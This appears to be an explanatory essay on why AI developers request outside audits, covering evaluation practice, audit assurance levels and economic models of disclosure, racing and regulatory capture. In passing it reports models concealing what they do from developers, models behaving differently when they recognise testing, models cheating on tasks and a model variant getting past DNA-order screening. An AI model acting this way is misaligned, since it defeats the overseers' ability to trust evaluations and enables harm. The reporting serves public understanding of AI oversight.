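# Why AI developers ask for outside audits and safety standards

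## What an outside audit of an AI developer is

In an outside audit of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company examine whether its safety claims are true and whether it follows the practices it has announced. The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and a few others. Several have been asking for outside checks since 2023, and the heads of two went further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that they would also have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access,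 according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

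A company that wants scrutiny but has trade secrets might behave this way, and so might one that only wants to appear open to scrutiny. Telling them apart requires shared terms. Speakers at a 2024 workshop on third-party testing counted the lack of such terms among the field's main problems, according to a summary by Freedom to Tinker.

### One claim, four kinds of check

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

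An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Between 2 and 9 April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology evaluations, gave two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology questions and laboratory-style tasks, then scored the answers. OpenAI had first switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content. The model scored higher than every human expert on written tests of expert knowledge, and its results on multi-step tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later test in which a variant of the newer model found a way past some of the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice.

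These are measurements, and a measurement leaves open how much help is too much. That takes a *standard*: a written rule or threshold against which someone can judge a product or a practice. Anthropic wrote one for itself under the name CB-1. As *CB Threat Models* reproduces it, a model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. (Standards can also cover reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests.)

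Anthropic no longer makes the simple form of this claim for its strongest models. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic science background who tried to develop such weapons. It later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The company now claims that the model could help, that safeguards stop it from doing so in practice, and that the remaining risk is "very low but not negligible". Questioning a model with its filters off cannot establish whether that is true.

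An *audit* is a check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. (The paper uses "evaluation" more broadly than most people do, to cover organisations as well as models.) In the weapons example, the auditor would start from the safeguards that Anthropic lists: classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges; exemptions for users whom the company has vetted by hand; and a bounty for anyone who reports a general way round the defences. The auditor would then check how many users have an exemption, who approved them and on what evidence, and whether all the traffic that should pass through the classifiers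 does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the sort of gap that an outsider who tested only the public product would never find.

*Certification* is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a standard, so that others can rely on the result without reading the audit. A certificate is only as good as its standard, so it matters who can change that standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, the company rewrote it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the company reports that its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A model that might have failed under the old wording passes under the new one. There may be a good technical reason for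 the change, but someone reading a certificate would not learn that the wording had changed. Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail.

### Who checks, and what they look at

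A third-party evaluator is an organisation, neither the developer nor its customer, that tests the developer's models or examines its practices. Developers still do most testing themselves. A developer knows its system best and has good reason to find faults that would embarrass it later, but it is also under pressure to launch on time. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told the 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A customer such as a bank or a ministry can also try a model on its own work before buying access, and refuse to sign. But customers have little reason to look for dangers to other people, and few have the expertise.

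Only a handful of these organisations matter so far:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, such as concealing from their developers what they are doing.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for studying how models behave.
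- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before and after release, often by voluntary agreement with the developer.

The British institute and its American counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes this as the first joint evaluation by the two governments' institutes. The model scored below human experts on biological research questions, except in some cases where the testers gave it bioinformatics software. The GPT-5.5 result came eighteen months later, but the tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

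A third-party auditor can still have ties to the developers it evaluates. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer with access to internal systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that Accenture also has a commercial arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

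Outside checks also differ in whether they examine a model or a company. Nearly all of those done before 2026 were model tests, usually with what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, meaning the tester can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's internal workings. They call it an "abstraction error" to treat such a test as if it settled the risk from the whole organisation. A developer can run a dangerous model internally without releasing it, have a model stolen, or overrule its safety staff the week before a launch, all without any change in the model's answers.

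Examining a company is quite different from running a test. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an early example. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research, and it gave METR non-public material to examine. METR assessed the company's reasoning and published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. SecureBio has begun a similar review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Embedded evaluators should go further. Amodei wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

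Brundage and colleagues rank outside audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation. At level four, the audit can rule out deliberate and material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level one, recommended level two for the leading developers in the near term, and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. One obstacle they name is that an auditor who has checked every training run the company disclosed still has to establish that there were no others.

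### How little the tests can yet establish

Even a well-run evaluation supports weaker conclusions than its scores suggest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who works on evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI well. Results vary for more reasons when evaluators test a product instead of a single model, and for still more when they test several AI agents acting together.

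The weapons example has a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, looked at the biological risk tests in developers' published model reports and found that around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically graded question-and-answer sets. Results from these sets are easy to compare across companies and over time, but answering virology questions is not the same as making a weapon. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who work at SecureBio, describe in *SecureBio AI* their effort to get past "does the model know biology" to whether a model gives people more means of doing harm. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester asked badly or ran out of time.

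Outside auditors often run out of time. SecureBio agreed to five business days to assess Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, but it got four and cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an assessment often needs at least 20 business days.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models now recognise their situation so well that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models do not believe anyone is watching. If he is right, a clean result on a test of behaviour (as opposed to ability) becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve.

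The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, could not tell NPR whether current evaluations are sufficient, but he counts them among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is pretty strong evidence that current systems that cheat on a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it. Evaluations seem able to find problems and narrow down some fears, but they cannot yet show that a model is safe. A law requiring them would help find problems, but much of its value would depend on what it required after a problem was found.

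### Motive, public benefit and private advantage

Arguments about why developers ask for checks tend to confuse three questions: what the firm wants, whether the rule it asks for would reduce risk, and whether that rule would help the firm against its competitors. Critics often argue that if a rule would help the firm, the firm's motive must be selfish and the rule must be bad. Their usual charge is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, against the public interest. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn this accusation. Defenders argue that a company's proposals must be good because its founders are evidently worried. Neither inference is valid, as a few hypothetical rules show.

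| What a developer asks the government to require | Does it reduce risk? | Does it favour the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A searching biology test before every release, which this developer already pays for and its rivals do not | Yes | Yes |
| A searching biology test before every release, which this developer's next model is the likeliest to fail | Yes | No |
| A quiz that every current model passes, at a flat fee that only small rivals will feel | No | Yes |
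| A quiz that every current model passes, with a fee for each model, when this developer has the most models | No | No |

Executives who worry about pandemics could ask for any of these, and so could executives who want less competition. Even the last row is open to self-interested executives, because people can misjudge their own interests. All eight combinations are therefore possible.

In practice, public benefit and private advantage often occur together. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would improve safety and also give developers that pass rigorous ones a competitive advantage. They consider this advantage a good thing because it rewards firms that really are more careful. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so the same three questions apply to them. It also isn't always possible to tell from a rule's text how it will affect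 competition. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, apply certain provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cites this as protection for small firms, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute that the exemption spares them the burden.

Motive is the hardest of the three to assess because nobody outside the firm can observe it. Conduct is easier to assess. Here, a *sincere request* is one the firm continues to support when the rule binds the firm itself and requires it to give something up. Asking for a rule takes no sacrifice, so the evidence comes from how the firm acts once a bill has a text, an evaluator has a critical draft, or a launch has to wait.

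The same test applies to promises that a company makes to itself. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of safeguards for increasingly risky models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level three. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that its policy by then contained general capability thresholds for level four but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company may have improved its policy with experience, or it may have weakened a commitment just as it began to apply, and we can't tell which from one episode.

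*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. If so, we have to judge the sincerity of each request separately rather than that of the company as a whole. A request can also be sincere in this sense and still be profitable. A firm may stand by a rule that costs it ten million dollars because it expects the rule to cost a rival fifty million, and its request would pass the test while still giving it an advantage.

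## Economic models in which a firm gains from being inspected

A firm can profit from being inspected even if the inspection doesn't harm its rivals. Economists described several ways this can happen long before anyone sold access to a large AI model. These matter for judging motive because a firm's request for inspection is poor evidence that it cares about safety if a purely selfish firm would have made the same request.

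### Buyers who cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) starts from used cars. The owner knows how good the car is and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In its example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer values them at 0.75 on average and won't pay 1. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

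Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what a seller would reveal if proof cost nothing. If a box can hold up to 100 apples and its label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the seller does best to disclose everything. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), buyers likewise take any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

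When the firm with the best product discloses its quality, the next best firm has a reason to do the same. Suppose three AI developers have models that would sell for 9, 6 and 3 if buyers knew how good each one was. Buyers know the three prices but not which developer is which, so they offer each developer the average, 6. The best developer publishes an audit and gets 9. Buyers would then offer the other two only 4.5, so the middle developer also publishes an audit and gets 6. Buyers can now infer that the last developer's model is worth 3, even if it publishes nothing.

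If an audit costs 2, the best developer still gains, because 9 minus 2 is more than 6. The middle developer would end up with 4, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying silent, so only the best discloses. In a second stable outcome, buyers already assume that a silent developer is the worst. The middle developer then pays for the audit, because it gets 4 with one and 3 without. A firm's gain from an audit therefore depends partly on whether audits are customary.

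| What each developer keeps | Best (9) | Middle (6) | Worst (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove anything | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Proof is free | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Proof costs 2 and only the best discloses | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Proof costs 2 and buyers expect it | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A law makes all three pay 2 for proof | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A law that forced audits on everyone would leave the best developer with 7, which it can get anyway by volunteering. So this model explains why a good firm would commission an audit of itself, but it gives the firm no reason to lobby for a law. (The firm might still lobby for a recognised standard, if buyers wouldn't believe the audit without one.)

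Grossman's argument is hard to apply to AI because it needs claims that a third party can check cheaply. A claim about the number of oranges in a box qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. "Our model is safe" is much closer to the doctor's claim. Where quality itself is hard to check, Grossman thinks a seller can offer a guarantee against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. Such guarantees don't help much with catastrophes, because the harm from an AI system could be too large for the company or an insurer to cover, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out.

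The argument also assumes that the firm knows its own quality. Suppose audits are free again, but each developer has only an even chance of having a test result to show. Some silent developers are then untested, and buyers will pay 5.25 for a silent developer's model. A developer that has tested its model and found it to be worth 3 can stay silent and sell at that price. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, found that a profit-maximising certifier would choose to create this kind of situation, in which some sellers learn their quality, others don't, and the market gets only partial disclosure. If that carries over to AI, a rule that makes developers run tests may do more good than one that makes them publish whatever results they have.

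The biggest gap, I would argue on the evidence of Askell and colleagues, is on the buyers' side.

Buyers have little reason to pay to protect other people, so their ignorance explains requests for audits of reliability and security better than requests for audits of catastrophic risk.

### A race that nobody wants to run alone

Catastrophic risk enters more naturally through competition between developers. Suppose two of them each choose between taking care and rushing, with these payoffs to the one choosing:

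| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

Each firm gets 1 more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, call it a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

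If an auditor catches a rushing developer with probability *p*, and a caught developer pays a fine of 2, rushing against a careful rival yields 4 − 2*p* on average. When *p* exceeds one half, this is less than the 3 that care yields, so neither developer gains by rushing if the other is careful. For example, if *p* is 0.75, rushing yields 2.5. Each developer now earns 3 instead of 1, so each would pay up to 2 for audits that cover both.

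If the same audit covers only one developer, its rival keeps rushing. The audited developer then gets 0 if it takes care and loses 0.5 on average if it rushes, both worse than the 1 it got with no audits. A self-interested firm can therefore want audits that bind every developer but refuse an audit that binds it alone. Askell and colleagues give a similar explanation for Microsoft's 2018 call to regulate facial recognition, which is that safeguards against misuse might not repay their cost while no law required them.

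The strength of the audit matters as much as its coverage. At a *p* of 0.25, both developers still rush, and each also loses 0.5 in expected fines. A firm that only wanted to escape the race would not want this audit. It would want auditors with enough access to find violations, and a penalty that is large compared with the gain from rushing. If a firm asks for a weak audit of everyone, it must have some other reason, such as reassuring the public or preventing a stricter law.

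Developers could sometimes be willing to take care without the threat of a fine if they trusted each other to do the same. If the payoff from rushing past a careful rival were only 2.5, a developer would take care whenever it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do so. Audits could provide that confidence. Repeated interaction also helps, because a developer that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow, provided that somebody notices. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this incentive by making the race more like a single round.

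Askell and colleagues also concede that the race may be milder than these payoffs suggest. Being first isn't always an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make failures expensive for these companies.

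*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher race with a single winner. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. In one case, the maximum capability is 1, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper's formulas then give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams consider each other's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero.

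When every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it accepts a 50% chance of disaster with a lead of 0.5 and a 90% chance with a lead of 0.1. A developer in such a race has most reason to want a binding rule when its rivals are close behind.

This creates an awkward problem for outside testing, much of which measures what models can do. If testers publish those measurements, they tell each developer how close the others are. An audit of safeguards carries less of this danger. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages, which depend on a race with a definite finish,

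 and developers already learn a good deal about each other from released products. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can itself get in the way of building trust.

### Choosing the inspector

So far the inspector has simply reported the truth. But inspectors decide what to reveal, and firms often decide which inspector to use.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no competitors. In a range of settings, the certifier's most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains. Suppose the three developers worth 9, 6 and 3 have no other way to prove their quality, and the certifier passes all of them. Buyers pay the average, 6, for a certified model and assume that an uncertified one is worth 3. Each developer will therefore pay up to 3 for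 the certificate, and the certifier collects 9 without giving buyers any information. If it published exact grades for a single fee, it could collect at most 6, because the worst developer would have no reason to pay.

The best developer here keeps only 3 after paying the fee, although its model is worth 9, so it should want a more informative certifier. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

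Real certificates often report only coarse results. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically keep exact results confidential and give only a pass or fail. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the exact figure. Failed applicants may also stay hidden, partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, as *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains. The paper also finds that forcing certifiers to name the failures would help sellers but could leave buyers less informed about quality, so more transparency about applications isn't necessarily an improvement.

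When a firm can choose its inspector, a tougher one is less likely to approve the product, but its approval is more persuasive. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this trade-off in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. Suppose buyers will adopt a model only if they expect it to score at least 10. The score is the sum of a part they can see and a hidden part, which is equally likely to be anything from −4 to +4. A developer with a visible score of 9 needs an endorsement that implies an average hidden score of 1. An inspector that approves any hidden score above −2 provides this, and approves 75% of the time. A developer with a visible score of 7 needs a hidden average of 3, so it must go to an inspector that approves only hidden scores above +2, which happens 25% of the time.

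The stronger developer can thus succeed with the more lenient inspector. Lerner and Tirole found that, in general, those with more attractive proposals choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, and the results largely supported it. Bodies that favoured the technology's owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as cheaper patent licences. The link was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where owners had more choice. This is decent evidence about patents and technical standards, but none of those cases involved certifying that a product would not cause a disaster.

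It follows that an AI developer's choice of a lenient auditor is weak evidence that it has something to hide. A developer with a good reputation may choose one because it doesn't need a stricter one. The public still has reason to object, because the auditor only has to satisfy the developer's users, who may not care about harm to others. One remedy is for evaluators to agree on minimum conditions, as several have done with AEF-1, so that developers gain less by looking for a lenient auditor.

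### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In his account, a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts people who value it, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. Economists have a similar idea. Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that economists had long seen reputations and brand names as private means of holding firms to their promises.

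In the race game, suppose recruits and customers add a reward to a careful developer's payoff, whatever its rival does. If the reward exceeds 1, care is the better choice even without a fine. A smaller reward still makes audits easier to design. With a reward of 0.4, the fine of 2 makes care the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 30%, instead of the 50% required without a reward.

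Amodei's evidence that such rewards exist comes mainly from hiring. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates say this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

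The story is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and know more about a developer's conduct than most customers do, but it is thin evidence. Amodei names no practice and no rival, and doesn't say how many recruits said this unprompted. The candidates heard the explanation from their new chief executive before they passed it on. They may also have had their own reasons for citing X. thezvi suggests that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will mention it, which could give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. And a company can become "more interested" in X without adopting it, or adopt it because of a lawsuit or a new law. Records of when rivals changed their practices, along with an independent survey of why candidates declined those rivals' offers, would be far more convincing.

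Amodei asks his recruits to tell others what attracted them to Anthropic, which counts slightly in his favour. A company that only wanted the best recruits would keep quiet about what attracted them, because rivals that copied it would become harder to beat. Still, Anthropic gives up little by spreading the message, which also advertises the company.

Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Thezvi replies that Anthropic draws rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the first does not justify the second if even the best practices are inadequate. He adds that Amodei himself says the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully, which weakens it as a reason for needing to lead.

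### Who would ask, when, and for what

A self-interested developer would behave differently under each of these models:

| Source of the gain | Who asks | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see quality | A developer that is better than buyers think | When buyers care about the risk but cannot check it | A believable audit of itself, whether or not rivals have one |
| Escape from a race | Any developer that would slow down if others did | When rivals are close and rushing looks dangerous | Audits of everyone, with real access and large penalties |
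| Choice of inspector | Any developer that needs an endorsement | Once buyers or officials expect a certificate | A lenient inspector if its reputation is good, a strict one if it is poor |
| Race to the top | A developer already known for care | While it competes for staff and customers | Visible practices that it adopts first and invites rivals to copy |

Amodei's three-step plan from September 2026 combines these patterns. Anthropic committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators, which fits a company that expects to benefit from openness. For limits on the pace of development, which would set the company back far more, he wants governments and the industry to act together, as a developer in the race game would. But someone who cared only about safety might divide the plan in the same way, because slowing down alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. A selfish firm in the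 race game would reject a check that delayed only its own launch, unless it gained enough recruits and customers to make up for the loss.

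## Economic models in which safety rules protect incumbents

The firms in the previous models gain because buyers trust them more or because a dangerous race slows down. A firm can also gain from a safety rule that burdens its competitors more than it burdens the firm. Such a rule protects incumbents, the firms already established in a market, even if it also makes everyone safer.

### Regulation that an industry acquires

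Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms want the state's power to coerce, which they can't get anywhere else. Cash subsidies would be simpler, but they attract new firms, which then share the money, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

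Industries also seek rules that restrict substitutes for their products. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways' average haul was long (trucks competed poorly over long distances), and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The effect of good roads could also mean that states with poor roads set lower limits to protect them from damage.

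An essay in ProMarket points out that Stigler overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the milder view that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. This milder view is the relevant one for AI audits.

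Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. So an exemption for small AI companies doesn't rule out capture, because large firms that wanted a law might accept the exemption to get it passed.

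### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a dominant firm gains from a burden on its smaller competitors. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising their costs can be cheap and immediately profitable. For instance, a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

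Suppose buyers want 100 units whatever the price. The dominant firm can make 60 at a cost of 5 each, and small firms supply the other 40 at a cost of 8 each, so the price is 8. A safety rule then adds 1 to the dominant firm's unit cost and 3 to the small firms'. The price rises to 11, the dominant firm's profit rises from 180 to 300, and buyers pay 300 more in total. In general, the dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost.

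The gain disappears if buyers can switch to firms the rule doesn't cover. If exempt foreign firms offered an equally good product at 8, the price would stay at 8 and the dominant firm would lose 60. This matters for AI because Chinese developers offer cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American law that left those models on the market would benefit American incumbents much less than one that also restricted them.

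The small firms in the example made no profit before the rule and make none after it, so they are no worse off. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) showed that a costly rule can even benefit every firm in an industry, because it holds down output as a cartel would. Unanimous support from an industry therefore doesn't prove that a rule is good for buyers. Amodei says an agreement among AI developers to slow down would need government support because of legal obstacles. Such an agreement could be suspected of benefiting developers at buyers' expense, although slowing down together is also the way out of the race game.

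### An audit that costs $20 million a year

An annual audit is a fixed cost, meaning it doesn't rise with each extra sale. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory focused on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost gives existing rivals no reason to raise their prices as long as they stay in the market, but it can cause some to leave and discourage other companies from entering. A company deciding whether to enter has to consider its average cost, which includes the audit.

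Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

The $20 million is an assumption, and a developer with one model would probably need less auditing than one with dozens. But unless the cost shrinks in proportion to revenue, smaller companies spend a larger share of their revenue on audits.

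An exemption like the ones in California and New York spares the smallest firms, but a firm that crosses the revenue threshold owes the full fee at once. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but owes $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $100 million in sales to recover the fee. The exemption therefore helps startups but not mid-sized challengers, which are more likely to threaten a leader soon. Because it depends on revenue rather than danger, it would also cover a laboratory that has billions from investors and nothing yet to sell.

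Developers of open-weight models may have less revenue to pay for an audit, because they give away much of what other companies sell. They also lose control of a model once they publish it, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model, by contrast, can show an auditor how it blocks dangerous requests. A standard that only a closed model could meet would exclude open ones even if the audit were free. Such a standard might be right for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models.

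### Moral allies and demanding standards

Costly rules are easier to pass when some of their supporters have nothing to gain financially. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. To his surprise, some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because illegal sellers do better when legal ones are closed. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

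In AI, people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and leading developers and firms that sell audits would be the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because one person can be both, such as a founder who fears a catastrophe and owns shares that a new rule would make more valuable. Yandle himself called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), but it's still useful for reading a bill clause by clause. Compulsory audits could please both groups, but only the Baptists would want a power to halt the leading developer's own training. Protection from lawsuits for any company that passes an audit mainly benefits companies.

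Economists have also studied how high an industry would set a standard if it could choose. Leland (1979) found that minimum standards can improve a market in which buyers can't judge quality, but that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. For example, suppose five patients would pay 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for an operation, and five surgeons can treat one patient each, all at the same price. The worst surgeon does 5 worth of harm. The public does best if the standard excludes only that surgeon. The other four then charge 4 each and take in 16. If the standard also excludes a perfectly safe surgeon, the remaining three charge 6 each and take in 18, and the patient who would have paid 4 goes without.

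Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators. If Leland's result applies here, industry should have a limited role, since a needlessly high standard could exclude all but the few evaluators that the leading developers already know. Developers may have the opposite incentive for tests of the models themselves. The three best surgeons know they will pass, but a developer can't be sure its next model will, so it may prefer a standard that is too low. Anthropic's rewriting of its threshold for novel weapons is a reason to worry about this.

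### Voluntary restraint that prevents a law

A company that expects to lose from a law can try to make the law seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this with firms that pollute. The firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Finally, the firms produce and sell under the resulting rules.

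Suppose the pollution does 50 worth of harm, and campaigners can spend 10 to win a law that cuts the harm to 20. The campaign is worth the money because it prevents 30 of harm. But if the firms first cut the harm to 30 themselves, the law would prevent only another 10. The campaign costs that much, so the campaigners would gain nothing by continuing. The firms would have avoided a third of the reduction that the law would have required.

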